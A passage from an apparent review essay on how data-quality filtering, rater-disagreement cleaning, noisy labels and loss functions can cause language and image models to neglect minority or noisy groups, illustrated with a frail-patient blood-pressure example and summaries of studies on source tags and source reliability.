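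Developers also use filters to remove abuse and pornography, but these can remove innocent text about the people whom abusers target. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5 percent of those that described people as not transgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged the sentences about transgender people slightly less often than the others. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate how often the filters are wrong overall. The study also concerns the people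 a text mentions, who may not have written it.

### Pictures and their captions

Models that learn from pictures need captions that describe the pictures, and web captions often don't. Developers therefore use CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and keep the picture-caption pairs whose numbers are most similar. Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) and kept the top 30 percent, as the developers of a well-known dataset had done. Of the English captions, 48 percent passed. Captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.

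The study also used software to guess the gender and age of people in 11,000 pictures that each showed a single face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent afterwards. Pictures of older women were especially likely to be removed. The study calls this "exclusion amplification" because a group that was already scarce lost a larger share of its pictures. Race did not follow this pattern, since pictures that the software grouped as white were the most common but passed the filter less often than those it grouped as Black or Latino.

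All these categories are guesses by software that makes more errors for some groups than for others. The differences may also reflect the captions, since some websites describe their pictures more carefully than others. Hong and colleagues audited the data but did not train a model on it.

### When raters disagree

Developers also clean people's judgements, such as the answer ratings used for fine-tuning. Some raters are careless, and their ratings tend to differ from everyone else's, so an obvious remedy is to drop the raters who disagree most. This raises agreement among the remaining raters whether or not the people dropped were careless.

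Suppose ten people judge whether an answer about the blood-pressure drug is patronising to old people. The eight who are under 60 see nothing wrong with it, but the two who are over 75 find it insulting. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 29 (64 percent) agree. If the company drops the two dissenters, agreement rises to 100 percent, but the data no longer includes the views of the older people the answer was written for.

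Keeping only unanimous judgements can also remove minority views. Suppose a fifth of the population holds a minority view and three randomly chosen people rate each answer. All three will hold the majority view 51.2 percent of the time, and all three will hold the minority view 0.8 percent of the time. Once the split judgements are discarded, 98.5 percent of the remaining labels express the majority view. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), a multilingual test of stereotypes in language models, keeps a sentence only if three native speakers assign it the same label. This makes the test items clear but drops any stereotype that only some speakers recognise.

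Careful raters often disagree on questions of judgement. The three raters in the study by Deas and colleagues all spoke African American Language and had studied linguistics. Their agreement on whether a native speaker had written a text was substantial, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement on whether the text reinforced stereotypes was −0.02. A developer who kept only the questions with high agreement would have discarded the raters' opinions on whether the texts reinforced stereotypes.

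*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a speech-recognition project, suggests a better basis for cleaning, which is to separate "hard but valid" examples, such as a recording in a dialect or a noisy room, from invalid ones, such as a recording with the wrong transcript. It warns that excessive filtering can erase dialects and rare terms, and proposes that native speakers settle doubtful cases. For ratings, a company could ask a dissenting rater the same question twice. A careless rater will often give two different answers, while a rater with a different view should give the same answer both times.

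None of these projects trained one model on all the raters' judgements and another on only the consensus, so they don't show how much difference the minority would notice between the two.

### What filtering gains

Filtering can save a lot of computing. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) cites English filters that let a model reach the same performance with as little as a tenth of the text. Without filtering, a smaller company may be unable to train a good model. Wettig and colleagues' experiment found a smaller but still useful gain, with selection for educational value helping about as much as training on 50 percent more randomly selected text.

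Filtering has also worked in other languages. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained several times on a small, high-quality selection did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared two filters for Arabic and got the most accurate model from the stricter one, which selected for educational value. But when *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) tried that kind of filter in German, the model did no better than one trained on the unfiltered text, although filtering with a different classifier did help.

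The gain also depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a dataset filtered to select text that resembles answers to instructions or plain explanations from Reddit. Training on FineWeb-Edu led to better scores on tests of educational knowledge, while training on DCLM led to better scores on tests of common sense. Developers who choose a filter by how well the resulting models do on exams will therefore tend to pick one that selects exam-like text.

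Human judgements of quality are not a reliable guide either. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) hired linguists to rate paragraphs in 11 European languages from four large web collections. Across the seven languages found in all four, the linguists accepted as proper running text 84 percent of paragraphs from both MaCoCu and OSCAR, 79 percent from CC100 and 64 percent from mC4. The researchers then continued training an existing model on each collection in five of the languages. CC100 gave the best results and OSCAR the worst, and quality showed no benefit even after adjusting for the size of the collections. The models were small and had already learned the languages, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit for models trained from scratch.

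The amount of computing may explain some of the disagreement. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The filtered text was better for the smallest models and for short training runs. Once a model had at least 330 million adjustable weights and had trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave lower prediction errors than any filtered version, even though the test texts were curated and two of the three sets were educational or synthetic. By extrapolation, the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token archive might become the better choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, but that is a long way to extrapolate from models with at most 7 billion weights. Still, the result suggests that filtering, like narrow eligibility in a trial, is mainly a way to get a result with fewer resources.

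### From removal to harm

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, links quality filtering to language models' weaker performance for speakers of nonstandard dialects. This weaker performance is well documented, but the review does not test whether filters cause it. These speakers' writing may have been scarce before any filtering. Even in the least filtered collection that Deas and colleagues examined, software found African American Language in only 0.18 percent of documents, so a neutral filter would also have left very little.

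Removal may also do a group no harm if the model can learn the same things from the remaining pages, and it can even be welcome. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors don't want companies to train models on their work, and the word list that removed African American texts from one collection also removed many texts that speakers of African American English considered inappropriate or stereotyped.

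To show that a filter does harm, researchers have to train models that differ only in the filter and test them on the people concerned. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) did this with models that match pictures to text, which developers commonly train only on pictures with English captions. It compared models trained on English captions only, on captions in all languages, and on the same worldwide captions translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion picture-caption pairs in training.

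| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Objects in mostly Western photographs | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for a mostly Western photograph | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only models did better than those trained on translated worldwide captions on the two Western tests, which are the ones developers usually report. They were worse on landmarks and sometimes mistook non-Western ones for Western ones, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. They also had more trouble with poor people's belongings. They recognised 62.4 percent of the objects in the richest homes but 29.9 percent in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the models trained on translated worldwide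 captions.

Filtering therefore did some harm to the people it left out, but it accounted for only a small part of their disadvantage. Removing the filter without translating the captions barely changed the overall score on household objects. Pouget and colleagues also found that much of the trade-off between the tests was avoidable. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English captions could match the English-only models on the Western tests and still do better on the others.

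For language models, the closest comparison is by Sabolčec and colleagues, who found that their filter did not lower scores on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. But all the datasets they compared it with had already been filtered in some way, so the comparison can't show how filtering as a whole affects those scores.

None of these audits looked at writing about frail patients. The educational filter tends to keep medical sites, so it might keep a hospital's summary of the blood-pressure trial. The GPT-3 filter gives lower scores to text that uses "I" and "you", so it might be more likely to remove a daughter's account of her mother's falls while taking the drug. However, filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations. To find out whether cleaning makes a model's advice worse for the 85-year-old, researchers would have to train models with and without such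 accounts, then ask both about patients like her.

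## What statistical theory predicts when clean and noisy groups are pooled

Strict eligibility rules and quality filters remove people before anyone fits a model. But a noisy group can stay in the data and still have almost no influence on the result.

Suppose investigators measure the blood-pressure drug's effect in 100 healthy 55-year-olds and 100 frail 85-year-olds. The true average effect is a drop of 10 points in the healthy group and 2 points in the frail group. Individual results have a standard deviation of 1 point in the healthy group and 5 in the frail group, though real results would vary much more. For simplicity, assume that each group's measured average equals its true average.

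### One estimate for two groups

Someone who wants a single figure for the drug's effect might use precision weighting, which weights each observation by 1 divided by its variance. Each healthy patient then gets a weight of 1 and each frail patient a weight of 1/25, so the estimate is

(100 × 10 + 4 × 2) / (100 + 4) ≈ 9.69.

The standard error is 1/√104, or about 0.098, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 9.50 to 9.88. This interval is very narrow and contains neither group's true effect. Half the patients are frail, but excluding them would have changed the estimate by only 0.31 points, to 10.

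Precision weighting works well when the drug has the same effect in everyone, giving a standard error of 0.098 compared with 0.255 for equal weighting. Here the two groups' averages differ by 8 points, or nearly 16 standard errors, so an analyst who tested the assumption of equal effects would reject it.

Weighting every patient equally gives an estimate of 6. This is the correct average for a population that is half frail, but it is off by 4 points for each group. A population with a different mix would need different weights.

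A model with a separate term for each group recovers both effects, estimating 10 for the healthy patients (interval 9.8 to 10.2) and 2 for the frail ones (1.0 to 3.0). The scatter makes the frail group's estimate five times as uncertain but doesn't pull it towards 10. A model can therefore favour the clean group only if it can't distinguish the two groups, and whether it then does depends on its loss function, the formula that scores its errors during training.

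### How a neural network can neglect noisy points

Training changes a network's predictions in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a prediction changes. With squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, whichever group the patient belongs to. A network that must give everyone the same prediction will converge to 6.

Developers who want a network to report its uncertainty often have it predict both a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², for each case. They commonly train it with the Gaussian likelihood, whose loss for an outcome *y* is

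½ log σ² + (*y* − μ)²/(2σ²).

The second term penalises errors less when the predicted variance is large, and the first keeps the network from predicting a large variance for every patient. The gradient on the mean is (μ − *y*)/σ², the error divided by the predicted variance. An error of 1 in a healthy patient, with variance 1, therefore produces a gradient of 1, while an error of 5 in a frail patient, with variance 25, produces a gradient of 0.2. This is precision weighting again, and it gives 9.69 if the network predicts the correct variances.

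But a network has to estimate those variances, and its estimates can include its own errors as well as the noise. Suppose it starts with a shared mean of 6 and fits a variance to each group. Each group's true mean is 4 points away, so the fitted variances are 1 + 16 = 17 and 25 + 16 = 41. Weighting by these moves the shared mean to 7.7. The healthy group now fits better and the frail group worse, so the variances shift again, and the mean goes to 9.2, then 9.8, and settles at 9.91. By then a frail patient counts 1/87 as much as a healthy one, and the frail group's fitted standard deviation is 9.4 instead of 5. The model is badly wrong about the average frail patient, but a doctor could at least see from the wide spread that individual results are unpredictable.

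This calculation is artificial, because a model that can give the groups different variances could also give them different means. But real networks can get stuck in a similar state. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a simple wave with a tiny, constant amount of noise. The network fitted the wave within 100,000 updates using squared error, but still hadn't after 10 million using the Gaussian likelihood. With the likelihood, it fitted one part of the wave early and estimated high noise for the rest. This gave less weight to the points it still needed to learn from, as if they were drawn for training about a hundredth as often.

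In another of their experiments, a network predicted how an object would slide when pushed. The Gaussian likelihood led it to fit the easy cases very accurately and ignore a fraction of the data. The ignored cases were the most important, because they recorded the physical interactions. Neglecting a point is reasonable if its outcome is truly random, but the loss function can't distinguish a random outcome from one that the network hasn't yet learned to predict.

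Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each point's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power β, with that multiplier held constant when computing the gradient. The gradient then divides the error by σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 weights all errors equally, as squared error does. At 0.5, their usual recommendation, the divisor is the standard deviation. On the sliding task, this cut the typical error by two-thirds.

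Because the correction puts less weight on precision, it can worsen the estimate of the variance. When only the mean mattered, squared error was the most accurate method, or statistically tied with the most accurate, on all 12 standard datasets. The same was true of the Gaussian likelihood on 5 of them and of the corrected loss with β at 0.5 on 7.

Researchers still use and modify this correction. *Halo* (2026), a forecasting method, adopts it. *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains the mean with squared error and uses the Gaussian likelihood only to fit the variance. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives uncertain points extra weight by multiplying the squared error by 1 + *w*σ, where *w* is larger for rarer outcomes. With *w* set to 1, each frail patient in the example would count three times as much as a healthy one.

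| Training method | Weight of a frail patient relative to a healthy one | Shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood, variances fitted | 1/87 | 9.91 |
| Gaussian likelihood, variances known | 1/25 | 9.69 |
| Correction by Seitzer and colleagues, β = 0.5, variances known | 1/5 | 8.67 |
| Squared error | 1 | 6.00 |
| Loss by Zhou and colleagues, *w* = 1, variances known | 3 | 4.00 |

Giving extra weight to uncertain cases can help in practice. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs. Compared with squared error, their full method reduced the average error for rare ages from 13.4 years to 9.9 and raised it for common ages from 6.7 years to 7.0. The full method also changes how the network represents the photographs, and without that change the error for rare ages was 10.8 years. An older method that corrects for rarity but ignores uncertainty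 had an error of 9.7 years for rare ages, so the gain may come more from the weight on rare ages than from the weight on uncertain cases.

If a network can tell the groups apart, all these losses have the same ideal solution, 10 for the healthy patients and 2 for the frail, but they differ in how quickly training reaches it. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and training uses plain gradient descent on the Gaussian likelihood with the correct variances. The frail group's estimate then closes its gap to the ideal value at 1/25 of the healthy group's rate. When the healthy estimate has reached 9.5, the frail one is at about 0.2. A developer who stopped training at that point would have a good model of the healthy patients but almost no model of the frail ones.

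### The same measurement error can hurt one group more

So far the noise has been in the outcomes. Errors in the inputs behave differently, and they can disadvantage a group even when every group has the same amount of error. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang prove this for linear regression, even with unlimited data, the same true rule for everyone, and random measurement error that is unrelated to anything else.

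One of their numerical examples can be put in medical terms. Suppose the amount of care a patient needs equals their true frailty, but the model sees only a questionnaire score, which adds a random error with a variance of 1. True frailty averages 1 in the younger group (variance 0.5) and 4 in the older group (variance 1), and there are twice as many younger patients. Across everyone, frailty has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8/3. The best linear prediction multiplies the score by

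(8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11,

then adds 6/11. Since a very high or low score is partly luck, the model moves every prediction towards the overall average of 2.

That is sensible for a patient about whom nothing else is known, but the average older patient needs 4 units of care, which is far from 2. The model predicts 3.45 for this patient, and 1.27 for the average younger patient, who needs 1. The mean squared error is 0.90 for the older group and 0.64 for the younger one. The older patients were measured no less carefully, but the model's predictions are worse for them because they are fewer, more varied and further from the overall average.

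Including age group in the model removes the average error in each group, since the model can then move predictions towards each group's average. But a younger and an older patient with the same questionnaire score would get predictions 1.8 units apart, even if they were equally frail. The squared errors would fall in both groups, to 0.34 and 0.52, but remain unequal.

Khani and Liang also added artificial noise to three real datasets that did not meet the assumptions of their theory. The gap in squared error between groups grew for predictions of crime rates in American communities, where the groups differed greatly, but not for predictions of grades among male and female law students, whose records were already similar. In their theory, random error in the outcomes would not have changed the fitted line, given unlimited data. An unreliable frailty score, used as an input, is therefore a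 different problem from a blood-pressure outcome that is hard to predict, though both make a dataset noisy.

### How one group's noise reaches another

With limited data, noisy outcomes in one group can affect predictions for everyone. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare one model trained on two groups together with two models that each learn from a single group. They define bias amplification as

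(gap in error between the groups under one shared model) / (gap in error under separate models).

A ratio above 1 means sharing a model widened the gap. Error here means the expected squared distance from the true rule, so it excludes scatter that no model could predict.

In the blood-pressure example, separate models have errors of 0.01 and 0.25, the squares of their standard errors, so the gap is 0.24. Precision weighting gives errors of about 0.10 for the healthy group and 59.18 for the frail one, so the ratio of the pooled gap to the separate gap is about 246. Equal weighting gives both groups an error of 16.07. The gap and the ratio are then zero even though the model predicts poorly for both groups, so a low ratio is a good result only if the errors are also low.

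The theory covers ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, including a version that imitates a simple neural network. It assumes that the data follow normal distributions and that the numbers of examples, features and adjustable weights are all large and in fixed proportion. Under these assumptions, the part of group 1's error that comes from limited data has the form

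*a*σ₁² + *b*σ₂²,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two groups' label noise, and *a* and *b* depend on the model, the group sizes and the spread of the features. Group 2's error has the same form with different coefficients. A separate model's error contains only its own group's noise.

Sharing can therefore help a noisy group. If the drug lowered blood pressure equally in both groups, equal weighting would reduce the frail group's standard error from 0.5 to 0.255 while raising the healthy group's from 0.1 to 0.255. Subramonian and colleagues found a similar benefit in a network that classified handwritten digits coloured red or green. They gave 5 percent of the red digits and 25 percent of the green ones the wrong label. Models trained separately on each colour differed greatly in accuracy, but a shared model did about equally well on both, because the shapes it learned from the cleaner red digits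 also applied to the green ones. In the blood-pressure example, the drug's effect differs between the groups, so what a model learns from the healthy patients biases its estimate for the frail ones.

The theory predicts that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are equal in size and the data contains no misleading shortcuts. In the calculations, the gap widened most when the model had more adjustable weights than examples and about as many features as examples.

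Studies of medical images examined what happens when one group's labels are wrong in a consistent direction, as when doctors miss a disease. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy for that group mostly recovered when the model applied the same rule to both groups, because the other group's labels were correct. In one test, accuracy fell for the correctly labelled group instead, probably because the model had learned a separate rule for each sex and so had less data for each. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that in mammograms, the errors also changed how the model represented other groups when it couldn't distinguish the mislabelled group. When it could, and the group was small, the errors mostly affected that group alone.

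Being distinguishable can thus protect the clean group from the noisy group's errors, but it also prevents the noisy group from benefiting from the clean group's better labels. Which effect matters more depends on whether the same rule holds for both groups.

Requiring a classifier to treat groups equally can also spread the harm from noisy labels to the group with clean ones. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) give an example in which one group has perfect labels and the other has 70 percent of its negative cases marked positive. A classifier trained only on the first group would find all of that group's positive cases. A classifier required to find the same share of recorded positives in both groups would find only half of the first group's positive cases.

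*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that with even a small amount of label bias in a disadvantaged group, omitting the group from training led to a smaller gap between groups in the share of positive cases found than including it did. This is the best argument in these studies for excluding people to get cleaner data, but it depends on the remaining people following the same rule as those omitted. Without the frail patients, the blood-pressure model would predict 10 for everyone. Correcting the labels instead would avoid that risk.

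### Which group a model learns first

People can differ in the inputs to a model, such as age or kidney function, as well as in their outcomes. The spread of those inputs is called feature variance and is separate from label noise. A varied group of patients may have a lot of either or both, and the two have opposite effects on learning.

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) derived how a linear classifier's errors change during training when two groups differ in size and feature variance. Each group's labels follow an exact rule, without noise. Each update is proportional to the error multiplied by the input, so people with larger inputs move the model further. When the groups' rules are similar and their average inputs are the same, the ratio of their initial learning speeds is about the ratio of their standard deviations, so a group whose inputs are twice as spread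 out improves about twice as fast at first.

Later in training, each group's share of the data also matters. With small updates, the model ends up favouring the group for which share × standard deviation is larger. Jain and colleagues tested this with a small nonlinear network and pictures of digits. One group made up a tenth of the data and had a standard deviation of 1 (a product of 0.1), and the other made up nine-tenths and had a standard deviation of 0.2 (a product of 0.18). As the theory predicts, the network did better on the small, varied group at first and on the large group by the end. Experiments with pictures of animals and vehicles showed a similar reversal.

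If the groups also have different average inputs, an earlier phase of training can favour the larger, less varied group. During this phase, the classifier relies on the difference between the averages, which happens to predict many of the labels. The favoured group can then switch twice during training. Measuring each group's error only when training stops could therefore mislead developers about which data the model learns from most easily.

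These results suggest that cleaner groups are not always easier to learn from. Suppose the drug's effect depends on kidney function, which is nearly the same in all the healthy patients but varies widely in the frail ones. We could learn almost nothing about that relationship from the healthy patients, however little noise there was in their results. In ordinary regression, the standard error of a slope is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the input. With the same number of people, a group with twice the outcome noise but four times the spread in kidney function would therefore give a slope estimate twice as precise. Entry rules that reduce scatter in the results by limiting variation in kidney function may also remove the evidence needed to predict how the drug would affect the 85-year-old.

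### From linear models to large networks

Most exactly solvable theories concern linear models, which leave out much of what large networks do. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified network often can't learn what a single unit of an ordinary nonlinear network computes, so bias may arise in other ways in real networks.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) extends part of the theory to nonlinear networks. It splits the training loss into a majority part and a minority part, and assumes that the minority part and its gradients are small, as they tend to be when the minority is small and its features vary little. Each solution for the pooled data then lies very close to a solution for the majority alone. Gradients are tiny near the majority solution, so a model that has learned only the majority's pattern may need much more training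 to learn the minority's.

Bachoc and colleagues measured this delay on a standard set of small pictures, keeping only 50 of the 5,000 training pictures in one of the ten categories. A network with 11 million adjustable weights took nearly four times as long to reach 90 percent accuracy on the rare category as it took to reach 90 percent overall. One with 42 million took about two and a half times as long. When they kept 4,000 of the pictures, there was no delay. These figures are for accuracy on pictures the networks had trained on, and the experiment tested the effect of rarity, not noise. Larger networks caught up sooner, but it would be rash to assume the trend extends to language models with billions of weights. Bachoc and colleagues describe a general theory as "largely open".

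Work on classifiers suggests one way label noise can slow learning even without precision weighting. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a network learning a real pattern from partly mislabelled examples. Correctly labelled examples strengthen the pattern and mislabelled ones weaken it. Early in training, when all examples have about equal influence, 100 examples with 30 wrong labels have a net effect of 70 − 30 = 40, compared with 100 for a clean set. The network fits the correctly labelled examples by the end of this first stage. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) proves that if the pattern is very weak relative to random variation in the inputs, ordinary training mostly memorises the variation instead. A noisy group may therefore take up a good deal of a network's training without teaching it much that applies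 to new patients.

Language models usually learn with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a model for giving low probability to the word that comes next. It contains no predicted variance, so the way a Gaussian likelihood gives noisy points less weight doesn't carry over directly. Frequency still affects learning, though. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple classifier trained with cross-entropy learns more common categories sooner, and finds a similar but slower pattern with squared error.

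Suppose 100 web pages say that a drug prevents strokes, and another 100, about frail patients, are evenly split on whether it does. If every page counts equally in training, a model that can't tell the two sets apart will minimise its cross-entropy by giving "it does" a probability of 75 percent. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, it will always answer that the drug works, and the disagreement about frail patients will disappear from its replies.

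A model that can tell the sets apart could give a different answer for each if the pages make clear which patients they concern and the model has enough capacity to store both answers.

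## Experiments on whether language models learn more from cleaner sources

To test whether a language model learns more from clean text than from messy text, researchers ideally need facts that the model can't already know and that appear in its training data a known number of times. Real medical writing meets neither condition, so several of the experiments use invented people. A program makes up each person's details, such as name, birth date and university, and turns them into sentences for the model to train on. The researchers then test how well the model learned them. Other experiments use material such as real web pages or mathematical problems.

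### Useful facts diluted with junk

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to measure how much information a model can store. Each person had six attributes, and a program chose among 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so the model almost never processed the same biography twice. They used the probabilities that the model gave to the correct details to calculate the minimum information it could have stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

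Allen-Zhu and Li then made these biographies only one-eighth of the training text. The other seven-eighths, the junk, described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that the model had almost no chance to learn about any of them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored up to 20 times less useful information. Longer training recovered most of the loss, and putting the same tag in front of every useful biography also recovered much of it.

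| Text mixed with the useful biographies | Appearances of each useful fact | Reduction in useful information stored |
|---|---|---|
| Junk | 100 | 20-fold |
| Junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| Junk | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| Junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Junk, with a tag on the useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| Junk, with a tag on the useful text | 300 | None |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times | 100 | None |

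The reductions are relative to a model that trained only on useful text, with 100 appearances of each fact.

The tag had no meaning when training began, but the facts that followed it kept recurring, so storing them reduced the model's later errors, while storing the junk did not. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if every web page began with the name of its site, a model could detect which sites are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

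The junk text in this experiment, though, used the same templates as the useful text and contained no mistakes, so a quality filter would have scored the two alike. The only difference was that the junk's facts recurred less often. The experiment therefore shows that models learn more from text whose facts recur, but not that they learn more from clean text in general.

Repetition may still favour the blood-pressure trial. Guidelines, textbooks and news reports all repeat its main result, while a daughter's account of her frail mother's dizziness appears once. A model would then learn the result and retain little of the account, however accurate it was. If hundreds of families described the same dizziness, the model could learn that too.

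### Source labels in real training data

A web page's address can serve as a ready-made tag. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. Without domain names, the same model averaged 55.7 percent after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

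Addresses therefore reduced the data needed by a third, although the model did worse on three of the ten tests, and the researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment. The gain of one percentage point is also small compared with the tenfold improvement that tags produced with invented biographies. Real web pages differ in so many ways that a model can probably recognise many sources without a label.

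It isn't clear that the model learned more from the better sites. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string of characters, the average score was again 56.7 percent. The model evidently benefits from information about which pages belong together, whatever the label is. The researchers suggest two explanations but test neither. The model may prioritise useful sources, or it may just organise what it learns better, without distinguishing good sources from bad ones. Only the first explanation would support the claim that models learn more from cleaner data.

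Labels affect a model's later answers. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of questions from a common-sense test. The model got 54.7 percent right with no address, 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training, but labels giving a page's topic or quality score made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores can also help if they are fine-grained. Combining two useful kinds of label brought no further gain. In *KoCo* (2026), labels that place each document within a map of human knowledge made training about 30 percent faster. Giving the trained model the label of a reliable source also improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether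 models repeat common misconceptions. At least one developer has adopted the practice. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, the model's training documents began with their type, language, domain and source.

Labels can also harm a model's performance. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and labelled half of the training strings with the grammar that had produced them. They then tested how well models continued unlabelled strings. Given only the first five symbols, a model trained without labels wrote a grammatical continuation 81 percent of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, models trained with labels did slightly better, at 83 to 88 percent compared with 82.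 Training with labels had apparently made the models worse at inferring the grammar from a few symbols. The same weakness might matter when a doctor asks a one-line question about a drug, which gives few clues to the kind of patient involved, but the study used no natural language.

### Learning which source is reliable

The experiments so far concern what a model learns while it is still learning which sources are useful. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source's track record affects what a model later learns from it. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

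In the first stage, the model trained on facts about famous people whose names the researchers had replaced with aliases. Some documents were definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers about the person behind an alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). The two tags were random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify an alias as Socrates when the answers described somebody else. No document stated which tag was reliable.

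The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other, and no questions or answers. Nothing in it indicated which definitions were correct. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Its answers matched the definitions more often when the definitions had the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. The model's errors in predicting the definitions were almost the same for both tags, so it had memorised both sets about equally well but used the reliably tagged set more when answering questions.

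Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. It also depended on how often each tag's definitions were true. When half of the definitions under each tag were true, the tag made no difference. When 95 percent of the first tag's definitions were true and 5 percent of the second's, the model absorbed the first tag's few false definitions more than the second tag's few true ones, even though the training data included answers that showed which definitions were true.

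That last result matters for the frail 85-year-old because medical journals are usually reliable, so a model might absorb a journal's overbroad sentence about "patients" more readily than a forum's correct warning about frail patients. But the evidence that models learn more from a source because it has been reliable is mixed. In a test that asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source, without giving the reliable one any extra weight.

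The researchers found some evidence for a mechanism. Each training example pushes the model's weights in a particular direction. Before the second stage, the researchers compared the direction in which a new definition would push the weights with the direction that would improve answers to questions about the same alias. The two directions were more alike for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning such a definition would also teach the model more of the answers. It remains unclear why training produces this similarity.

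Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, obtained a similar result with named sources. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one attributed to TechNews and the other to BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two. They then asked the model about the other 20.

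| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave TechNews's description of other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The last figure is close to chance, given how much the results varied between runs. When TechNews had been right 75 percent of the time, the model repeated its description in 92 percent of cases. That is sensible when choosing a single answer, since TechNews was the more reliable source for every chatbot, but someone who read only the answers would have little idea how often it had been wrong. Berglund and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence, which might have reflected the source's record better.

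### Newspapers against novels

A trained model has already processed many real newspapers and novels, whereas random tags and fictional news outlets are new to it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether such a model learns more from some styles of writing than from others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts. For example, five texts in a newspaper style might give one birth date for Olivia Hamilton, while five in the style of a novel gave another. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on all these texts, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of the two versions.

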